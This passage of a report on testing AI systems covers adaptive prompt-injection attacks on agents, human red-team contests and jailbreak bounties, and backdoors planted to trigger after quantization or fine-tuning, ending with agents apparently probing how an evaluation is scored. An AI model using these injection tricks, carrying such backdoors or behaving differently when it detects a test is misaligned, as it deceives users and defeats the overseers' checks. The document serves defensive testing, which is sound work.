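An adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is usually a poor attack. The researchers suspect that the disguise also made the request less persuasive to the assistant. They tried only one handwritten attack, on a small model that ignored every injection in one of the three sets of tasks even without a defence. They work for a company that builds tools of this kind, though they were open about these limits. They didn't try the most obvious attack, doing harm using only permitted actions. Restricting actions is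 probably sounder than filtering text, because the rules don't depend on recognising an attack, but this experiment adds little evidence for that.

#### Web agents and pop-ups

Some agents use websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to a harmful download or a fake login page. The adaptive attacker had ten rounds to change a pop-up's wording and appearance, using feedback from the defence.

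Most of the defences hardly worked even against the fixed pages, so the adaptive attacker had little left to gain. SnapGuard, an exception, held the fixed pages to a 15.9% success rate against agents that receive both a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether a button is dangerous. An attacker who can choose the background can change that measurement, and the adaptive pages succeeded 80.6% of the time.

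The researchers also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The attack success rate then fell to 0%, but they measured this only on the fixed pages and didn't run the adaptive search again. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the same kind of agent, so it seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

#### Opponents who want money

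An opponent can exploit an agent without hiding instructions. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had language models play four economic games against an opponent that a search program improved using only the opponent's profits. In one game, two players divide 100 units and each has costs of 30, which leaves 40 units of profit to share. Either player can walk away with nothing.

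Before the search, the opponent made a profit of between 20 and 22 against each of six models, about half the available profit. Afterwards it made between 39 and 65. All six models lost money on average, although they could have refused every bad offer. The opponent had learned to invent rules and deadlines and to make false claims about the scoring. A filter trained on known prompt injections might miss many of these messages.

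The researchers had each model write itself a short list of rules based on its worst games. With these rules, all six made a profit, but mainly against the same opponent that had beaten them before, so this was a static test. When the researchers let the opponent search again, most models still did well and a minority needed further rounds of repair.

#### A stronger attacker

Kurakin and colleagues used the strongest automated attacker in these studies. They set 16 agents to work on each of 100 scenarios, in eight teams that shared notes and could look at each other's best attempts. The agents tried to make the target model use a tool unrelated to its task. The tool did no direct harm, so a model couldn't pass merely by recognising something dangerous.

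Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack for 150 queries in 87 of the 100 scenarios, and for the full 320 queries in 66. Three leading open-weight models each resisted attack in only one scenario. The researchers switched off the protections that Google normally puts around Gemini, so the product should do better than the model alone.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When earlier Gemini Flash models ran the attack with the same 150 queries, Argon resisted in every scenario, so a tester with only those models would have reported a perfect score. Argon's score was also still falling when the queries ran out, so more queries could have lowered it below 66.

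What Tramèr's team said about automation is now partly out of date, because a language model can read a description of a defence and devise an attack for it, as the program attacking MELON did. People still have to decide what counts as breaking the defence and check that the program has done so.

### Which defences held

No defence in these studies stayed both secure and useful against a strong attacker with a large budget. The table lists the defences that did best.

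| Defence or model | Successful attacks | Attacker's budget | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with various defences | 47% to 81% of tasks | 800 queries per task | Nasr and colleagues expected parallel searches to do better |
| RETA | At most 7.5% of cases | Six search methods on 40 cases | Tested by its designers on small models |
| CaMeL | None | 12 rounds | Most ordinary work no longer gets done |
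| Progent | 2.6% of cases | One handwritten attack | Weak attack on a small model |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% of scenarios | 320 queries by a team of agents | Still getting worse at the limit |

The lowest attack success rates mostly come from tests with the smallest attack budgets. RETA, CaMeL and Progent may be as strong as their results suggest, but nobody has yet attacked them as hard as Nasr's team attacked MELON. They are the natural candidates for a harder test because each either controls what the assistant does or trains it to check its own actions, rather than relying on spotting suspicious text.

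### Budgets, comparisons and graders

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Designers sometimes complain that no real attacker has the unlimited budget that such tests assume, but Nasr and colleagues argued that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on rented hardware. Most of the attacks needed few resources anyway. When the genetic search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

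The complaint is stronger when it is about feedback. Nasr's program received the detectors' confidence scores, and the program that attacked web agents received SnapGuard's measurements. A stranger emailing a company gets neither, though he can if he buys his own copy of the filter, so whether the complaint holds depends on the threat model. Testers can run the search once with the feedback and number of attempts they expect a real attacker to have, and again with far more of both. If the defence survives only the first test, it depends on limits that the company has to enforce, such as locking out suspicious senders.

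Expectations about query budgets also go out of date. The attacks on Gemini 4 Argon showed that an attacker can achieve more with the same number of queries each time a developer releases a stronger model.

A second objection, which is largely right, is that success rates from different studies can't be compared. Spotlighting let through more than 95% of attacks in the 2025 study and 25% in the AppWorld tests a year later, but the defence hadn't improved. Wang and Xiang's team used a different model, different tasks and 12 rounds instead of 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues warned against using even their own twelve results to rank the defences, because they had tested each defence on its original tasks.

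Comparisons within one study are safer, especially between a defended and an undefended system that face the same attacker. In the AppWorld tests, Spotlighting cut the attackers' success rate from 50% to 25% and lowered the assistant's ordinary performance by about two points. When it was used with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the attacker had 800 queries, it changed the success rate by one point. Together, these results suggest that Spotlighting slows down attackers who make few attempts but does very little against those who make many.

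The choice of attacking model can distort even a careful comparison. In the *MetaPI* tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in only 29% of attacks because it often refused to write prompt injections, while several other models reached at least 50%. A tester who used it might wrongly attribute the low success rate to the defence.

Automated graders can mistake repeated phrases for successful attacks. They can also miss real successes, and contest organisers had to appoint human judges to hear appeals. It is safest to choose goals that a simple program can check. Kurakin's team counted an attack only if the model used exactly the right tool with almost exactly the right details. In the economic games, the opponent's profit was the score, so the search needed no judge.

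Some harms can't be checked so cleanly, so someone has to decide what counts as an attack. Wang and Xiang's team asked what the person who supplied the text was entitled to decide. A job applicant who exaggerates his experience in his CV is committing ordinary dishonesty, but if his CV gets the assistant to record that the personnel department has approved him, the attack has succeeded. A grader that checked only whether the assistant recommended him couldn't distinguish the two cases.

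## Running human red teams

People still find attacks that automated searches miss, as they did in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. A company running a human red team has to decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, what counts as success, how to pay them, how long the testing should last and what to record. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from public contests, most of them run by one company.

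### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online arena where anyone can compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran in the arena from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models working as agents with simulated tools. In one of the 44 scenarios, the contestant had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user identified as 14 years old. The organisers hid the models' names and added new scenarios each week.

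More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions. Prompt injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for requests typed straight into the chat.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest with a harder task on the same platform in late 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harm and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

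Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between January and August 2026. In October the company opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest's targets include the software that companies ship around their models. Another contest ran from 16 to 27 November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates per attempt for its 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

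### Whom to recruit

A company's own engineers know the system and can start immediately, but they probably share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it. Hired specialists bring experience from other systems. A public contest brings variety, which the late 2025 results suggest is very valuable.

Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks that had nearly identical wording and worked in several scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, telling the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote all the attacks in one of the next three groups. Without those four people, the organisers might have missed some of the most reusable attacks in the contest. A company that hires five specialists is unlikely to include the one person who would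 have thought of the control panel.

Good red teamers can come from unrelated fields. The best performer in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. His company sells access to such people, so he has some incentive to say they are scarce.

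Microsoft also recruits for variety through an alliance with universities, independent researchers and regional experts, which Siva Kumar (2026) announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. A regional expert might notice that a filter misses attacks in Portuguese, which a team of English speakers would be unlikely to try.

For systems too sensitive to show to the public, Gray Swan runs private arenas in which vetted people sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. These arenas preserve secrecy but exclude most of the people who take part in public ones.

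### What to tell them

A red team that is told nothing about the system has to find things out for itself, which shows how much an outsider could learn but takes time. If a real attacker can watch a target for a year and the red team has two weeks, the team will spend most of that time learning what the attacker would already know. For most exercises it is better to give the team everything that the testers' table marks as public or learnable, so that it can spend its time attacking.

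Whether to give the red team earlier test results is a harder decision. A team that has read them won't waste days on attacks that the engineers have already blocked, but it may also adopt the earlier testers' assumptions about where the danger lies and look for new wordings of old attacks. To reduce this risk, the team can work without the old reports at first and read them halfway through the exercise. A team that starts with the reports can't later work free of their influence.

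### What counts as success

The organisers should write the scoring rules before anyone attacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI does this when it tests whether a model will help with hacking. Graders first score what the user asked for without looking at the reply, because the more dangerous the reply, the more malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to doing harm. A program that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check his own code and a critical one if he named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, since an attacker can ask for a tool in three innocent-looking pieces. They also count refusals of legitimate requests as failures.

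The rules for the email assistant could be simpler. The engineers could plant a fake payroll file containing a unique number and count an attack as a success if that number leaves the company.

Contests need a quick verdict and a way to challenge it. In the spring 2025 contest, an AI judge decided first, and government experts heard appeals. In the later contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent had hidden it from the user. Contestants could try an attack and submit it for judging only if they liked the result. They submitted 67,634 of their 272,000 attempts, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

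### Pay and time

The spring 2025 contest had a prize fund of $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack. The later contest paid less than $5 for each. This is very cheap, but it may not attract people who could sell a good attack elsewhere. Companies pay far more for single serious flaws. OpenAI's top reward, which rose to nearly $172,000 in November 2026 according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, is about as much as the spring contest's entire prize fund.

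Prizes suit a large crowd, because the organisers pay only for results. For a small team doing slow work, wages are better, because people are still paid when they spend a week on an idea that fails. Organisers can also reward more than the number of successful attacks. The spring contest had prizes for speed and for being the first to break a model, and Nasr's team gave $200 for the shortest working prompt in each challenge.

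How long a red team should run depends on when it stops finding new kinds of weakness, and the number of successes is a poor guide to that. In the late 2025 contest, successes against every model rose roughly in a straight line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. But some of that rise probably came from people reusing a template that already worked, so testers should plot new kinds of weakness instead.

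Even a long period without new findings can leave many weaknesses undiscovered. Suppose a team finds new kinds of weakness at a constant average rate, and has found none in its last 100 hours. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as one every 33 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker with 500 hours might find about 15.

### Recording the attempts that fail

More than 95% of attempts failed in both contests. Reviewing the failures as well as the successes shows what the team tried, and therefore what it never tried. A useful log includes the idea behind each attack, the exact input, what stopped it, and how long the attacker kept at it, because an idea that somebody dropped after ten minutes should not be recorded as one that the system resists.

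Knowing what stopped an attack matters most when a system has several layers of defense. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena for automated attackers and defenders that sends every attack to the model, even if the filter blocks it. The model's answer to a blocked attack is scored but not delivered, which distinguishes weak attacks that the filter caught from dangerous ones. The log also records whether the filter blocked the attack, the filter changed the reply, or the model refused on its own.

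In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect record although it blocked nothing, because the model itself refused every time. A company that trusted this record and then moved to a weaker model would have had no protection. Human teams can check whether the model would have refused blocked messages anyway by replaying them later against a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off.

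### Testing banks without warning the defenders

Financial regulators have developed threat-led penetration testing, a form of red teaming that simulates opponents who study their target. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo these tests, normally at least every three years.

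A small control team inside the bank agrees with the regulator on which critical functions to test. A threat intelligence firm then studies which groups are attacking similar banks, how they work, and what an outsider can find out about this one, and uses its findings to write attack scenarios. The red team carries them out against the bank's live systems, for at least twelve weeks under the EU rules. The control team knows about the test, but the bank's security staff do not. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, and record the help. Afterwards the attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank plans repairs.

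Not telling the defenders about the test shows whether they notice the attack and how they respond. It also puts live systems at some risk, so the control team can stop the test at any time. The leg-up is a sensible way to deal with the shortage of time, because it lets the red team test the inner defences without claiming that the outer ones failed.

Current intelligence keeps the scenarios realistic, but it describes what criminals already do. An opponent who has read about last year's attacks may try something else. The EU rules partly address this by allowing one scenario to be forward-looking and invented.

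AI testing has adopted parts of this practice. Developers bring in outside attackers, and the October 2026 contest tested products as well as bare models. In public contests, however, the defenders are forewarned, because the developers sponsor the contest and know exactly when it runs. The organisers also make up the scenarios with the developers' help, without a separate study of who is attacking such systems.

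The company with the email assistant could tell only two managers about the test and have outsiders send attacks from ordinary addresses for three months. If the attackers needed 90 messages to get past the filter, the company would learn whether anyone on its security team had noticed the first 89. A bank may have to run a similar test, because DORA's tests cover the systems behind critical functions and some of those systems now contain AI.

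### Anthropic's test of its classifiers

In 2024 Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded.

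The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. In total, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

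The two tests involved similar hours of work but had different outcomes. Both the defence and the testers had changed, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. The first result gave some evidence about the prototype, but much less about any filter that customers would tolerate.

In May 2025 Anthropic opened another bounty, by invitation, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version. Such safeguards have improved across the industry, but they still break. In November 2026 Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the chemical weapons safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

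### DARPA's battlefield red team

Through its SABER programme, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is trying to build a red team for battlefield AI that can serve as an example for others. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could access the model's inner workings. Nobody knows how well those attacks would work in the field.

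The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), told possible contractors in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the red team would spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and nine months attacking a drone. It may combine physical tricks such as camouflage with hacking, jamming and attacks on the AI itself. Unlike in a bank's test, the owners of the vehicle and drone cooperate with the attackers. The programme covers AI that recognises and classifies things, not AI that generates text.

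DARPA will measure the team four times in each exercise, with the formula

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (weighted average of P, T and C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled for comparison. Suppose the attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 10, so P is 0.5, and T and C are also 0.5. With equal weights, the team scores 2. The goal for the last experiment is a score 40% higher than the starting one, or 2.8 here. The team could reach it by slowing the vehicle further, or by cutting time and cost by 43% each while doing no more damage than before. Cheap attacks are a real danger, so rewarding them is reasonable, but a rising score doesn't mean the team has found a new weakness.

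SABER is still at an early stage, and the public announcements so far are about contracts rather than results. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If preparation began in February, that exercise began around June 2026 and will end around March 2027.

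### How a red team develops blind spots

People who learned red teaming together tend to try the same attacks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 1,674 users of a site with 30 hacking challenges for language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but only 5.2% of users automated anything. Part of this gap may reflect skill, because better attackers may be more likely to write programs. Still, a red team that types every attack by hand poorly represents an opponent who automates.

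A second team can reveal shared habits. If it isn't told what the first team found, the overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first team found two thirds of the second team's weaknesses. If it also found two thirds of all weaknesses, there are 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

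Using the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many weaknesses are left works only if the teams are independent. A large overlap would suggest that almost nothing is left, but two teams from the same firm could produce one just because they share habits. Alternatively, the company can show the second team everything the first one tried, including the failures, and ask it to try something else. This doesn't estimate how many weaknesses are left, but if the second team finds a new kind of weakness within a week, the company knows that the first team's search was too narrow.

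Red teams are tempted to reuse last year's attacks because they often still work. One common attack in the spring 2025 contest inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already approved the request. In the contest at the end of that year, the same trick had the highest success rate of 27 strategies. A team that relies on it will have plenty to report, so it has little reason to invent anything new. The company can run all the old attacks automatically before the team arrives and pay only for new ones. It can also change who is on the team. DORA lets some firms use their own staff as attackers but requires them to hire outsiders for every third test.

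Rewards can narrow a search too. One template in the spring contest had a gap for any harmful request, and it worked in 58% of the scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Flash. With a prize for each success, the template's inventor would be paid repeatedly for finding one weakness. The organisers of a contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, wanted major flaws rather than one-off jailbreaks. They gave their grand prize for the best single submission, as the winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A company can check its own results by grouping successes that exploit the same weakness and counting the groups. A person should do the final grouping, because a program that compares wording will count a reworded attack as a new one.

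The rules of an exercise can also forbid what a real opponent would do. For a fair comparison, Dziemian and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of their models, though many customers use it. They also limited each attack to a single turn, so nobody could build up to a request gradually. SABER leaves out ordinary hacking and jamming unless they affect the AI, but a real enemy might stop a drone by cutting its power instead of attacking its AI. Bastian himself complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

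Most limits on what a red team may do have good reasons behind them, such as safety, cost or a fair comparison. The company can check for gaps by noting beside each limit which other test covers what it rules out. If no test does, that is a possible blind spot. The company can then give one or two team members a goal, such as getting a fake payroll file out of the building, and let them use any lawful means, which might include ignoring the filter and phoning someone in accounts.

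## Checking systems built to pass the test

A red team attacks a finished system, but some opponents act earlier, while the system is being built. A supplier who knows what the test will look like can build a system that behaves well during the test and differently afterwards. Test results for such a system can be accurate without showing how it will behave for customers.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

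Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat American emissions tests. Regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. According to US criminal charges reproduced by Derechos, Volkswagen's software recognised these schedules and switched the car to a mode that met the limits on nitrogen oxides. In normal driving the software turned down the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* dates the scheme from about May 2006 to November 2015 and puts the number of US cars at about 590,000.

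Testing more cars in the laboratory wouldn't have helped, because every one of them would have passed. Keeping the schedule secret wasn't practical either. Regulators use a fixed schedule to compare cars, and manufacturers need to know it to design a car that meets the limits.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery of the scheme to a 2014 analysis of the cars' emissions in use by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Emissions were high in both older and newer cars, which cleaned their exhaust in different ways, so a fault in one component was an unlikely explanation. EPA and California's regulators then investigated and uncovered the software.

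The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. A week later, it told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for software like Volkswagen's (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone.

A road test is hard for a car's software to recognise because the tester can vary the speed, hills, weather and length of the drive. Software that turned on the emissions controls whenever the car might be under test would have to leave them on nearly all the time, as regulators intended. But road results are noisier because no two drives are alike. A fortyfold difference in emissions still stands out, but a 10% difference caused by cheating might not. It makes sense to keep the laboratory test for comparing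 cars and use road tests to check whether the laboratory figures can be trusted.

### Models that change when users compress them

The closest counterpart in AI involves compression. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which developers usually store at 16 or 32 bits each. To run a model on a laptop or small server, people often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Rounding normally changes a model's answers very little, so a tester may examine the full-precision version and assume the result holds for the compressed one.

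That assumption is unsafe because many full-precision weights round to the same compressed value. If the rounding is to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so each compressed value corresponds to about 4,000 full-precision ones on average. An opponent who wants the compressed model to misbehave only has to control what each weight rounds to. He can still adjust the full-precision weights within the ranges that round to those values, and with billions of weights he can often make the full-precision model behave well while the compressed one misbehaves.

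*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) showed this with image classifiers. One altered model labelled 93% of images correctly at full precision but only 10% at 8 bits, the rate expected from guessing among ten labels. The unaltered network lost no accuracy at 8 bits.

Three years later, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They altered StarCoder-3b, a small model that writes computer code. At full precision, 82.6% of the altered model's code was free of the security flaws they checked for, but after 8-bit compression less than 3% was. The original model had scored 70.5%, so a buyer who compared the two at full precision would have judged the altered one safer. Its scores on general tests of programming and knowledge hardly changed. The security figures cover only four kinds of flaw, all of which the researchers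 had trained the model to produce, so they don't measure how secure its code was in general.

### Which compression method the opponent expects

An outsider who uploads a model to a public site doesn't know how each user will compress it. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (August 2026), Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues measured how much this uncertainty hinders an attacker. They altered two translation models so that, once compressed, the models would swap friend and enemy in military messages translated from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the terms in the test set.

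The researchers then prepared both models for 8-bit compression and tried three 4-bit methods. The table gives the share of friend-or-enemy terms that came out reversed.

| Model | 8-bit, the method the attacker expected | NF4 (4-bit) | INT4 (4-bit) | FP4 (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84% | 46% | 5% | 5% |
| M2M100 | 86% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The number of bits alone doesn't determine how many terms a model reverses, since NLLB-200 reversed nine times as many under one 4-bit method as under the other two. In a separate experiment, the attackers planted a political slant in two chat models, and almost all of it disappeared when the compression changed from 8-bit to 4-bit.

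These results suggest that a company benefits somewhat from not announcing which compression method it uses, but I would not rely on that secrecy for much.

Egashira and colleagues prepared their models for three common methods at once. An insider, such as the contractor who installs the system, already knows the method.

The exact percentages are weak evidence because Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models of about a billion weights and with artificial messages. NLLB-200 also reversed 56% of terms at 8 bits in one experiment but 84% in another. The researchers' practical conclusion, that testing the exact compressed version would have exposed the behaviour in every case, is more reliable.

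Even then, testers who checked only a standard measure of translation quality might have accepted the compressed model. In the main translation experiment, 4-bit compression made M2M100 reverse 85% of the terms, but its score on that measure fell only from 33.4 to 31.3.

### Models that change when users train them

Many companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes models built to behave normally until a user fine-tunes them. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and rewarded the model for misbehaving afterwards, while keeping its behaviour beforehand close to an ordinary model's.

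In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was advertising. The altered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning, and in 65% of its answers to unrelated questions after the researchers fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. In another, the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. An altered 3-billion-weight Llama model complied with 3% of them before fine-tuning on mathematics and 95% afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning weakens the safeguards of unaltered models too, so the 95% should be compared with the 24% for an unaltered Llama given the same extra training.

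Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack remarkably robust to the user's choices, but their figures are more mixed. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on medical questions produced advertising in 44% of answers with their default settings, 9% with LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small add-on, and under 1% with a different optimiser. Fine-tuning on general instructions hardly triggered the advertising. This may not bother an attacker whose model is downloaded by thousands of people, since only some of them need to choose settings that trigger the advertising. But a tester who fine-tunes the model slightly differently from the eventual user could miss the behaviour completely.

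The researchers also found a cheaper check that needs no fine-tuning. Compressing the small Llama model to 4 bits brought out the advertising, and so did adding random noise to the weights, but compressing it to 8 bits did not. A tester can therefore compress a downloaded model to 4 bits and repeat the safety tests before paying for fine-tuning. This is worth doing now, but the check is public, and an opponent who expects it can try to train the model to behave well at 4 bits too.

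No modification reliably removes planted behaviour from a suspect model. Hong and colleagues found that retraining a whole image classifier removed the behaviour they had planted, but the same kind of retraining would trigger the behaviour that Gloaguen and colleagues planted.

### Testing the version that people will use

Suppose the company with the email assistant replaces its commercial model with an open-weight one. It downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on old office mail, and compresses the result to 4 bits per weight so that it fits on the company's server. The testers should run their main tests on that final file, with the same software and settings the staff will use. They can record the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it again on the day of installation.

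Next, the testers list the changes that somebody is likely to make to the model later. If the company might use either of two compression methods or none, and might or might not fine-tune the model, there are six versions. Testing all six in full may cost too much, but the testers can run a shorter set of tests on the less likely versions, then the full set before anybody switches to one of them.

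They should also give the same messages to the full-precision model and the final one, then read the pairs of answers that differ most. Nobody needs to guess the harm in advance, because a reader who saw "ally" in one translation and "enemy" in the other would notice the problem. Dardini and colleagues recommend such comparisons but haven't yet tested how well they work. Fine-tuning changes many answers for good reasons, so the differences are easiest to interpret when only compression separates the two models.

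Varying the test conditions can expose an assistant built to pass the test, as driving on the road exposed Volkswagen's cars. Testers can change the date on the server, the language, the names of people and companies, the length of the conversation and the wording of the standing instructions. The date matters because a system can be built to change its behaviour after testing ends. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and later began to reject them. A software update introduced the change with a delay of several months to make detection less likely, so a tester who tried the updated printer for a week would have found nothing wrong.

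Finally, the testers check who trained the model, who modified it afterwards, and whether the downloaded file matches the one the developer published. This protects the company from a stranger who uploads an altered copy of a well-known model, but not from the developer itself. Knowing who made their cars did not protect Volkswagen's buyers.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Compression and fine-tuning are convenient triggers for a tester because there are a limited number to try. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, and that trigger can be almost anything. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about ten billion years to try them all.

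A better search might find more backdoors, but no practical search will find some of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application's last few digits.

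One of their constructions works with any model and uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a component that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. Someone who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing some triggered applications wouldn't help them make a new one. But an inspector who could read the model's internals might notice the component that checks signatures.

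The other construction defeats that inspector too. The firm uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can tell the result from an honest model, even given all the weights and the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover large language models, but it rules out any general guarantee that a thorough enough inspection will find every backdoor.

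If detection can fail, the bank might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each application can mask the small changes that carry the trigger, but the bank has to know roughly how large those changes are. A firm that knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that survives it. In this case, announcing the protocol in advance does help the opponent, and the bank would do better to choose the noise after the firm delivers the model. Even then, the firm might have built a trigger so large that enough noise to stop it would ruin the model's ordinary decisions.

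The bank could also demand proof that the firm ran the agreed training correctly, using random numbers that the bank supplied. That would block the second construction but require considerable computing. It works when the firm only provides computing power, but is much harder to arrange when the bank is paying for the firm's expertise and can't specify the training.

An opponent who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that such an opponent can't plant a backdoor with this kind of protection if the hidden rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn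 it from the attacker's examples either. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which he may not have until after an attack, and the theorem covers reconstructing a known backdoor, not detecting one.

By tracing a model's origin, testers therefore also learn which of these results applies. If they trust whoever trained the model and doubt only some of the data, they have a fair chance of reconstructing a backdoor once they catch some triggers. If they doubt the trainer, they should assume a backdoor may be present whatever the tests show, and restrict what the system can do, as they would against attacks on a system in use.

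### Systems that can tell a test from use

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the emissions test, but a capable AI model might learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, and adjust its behaviour. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how it was scored.

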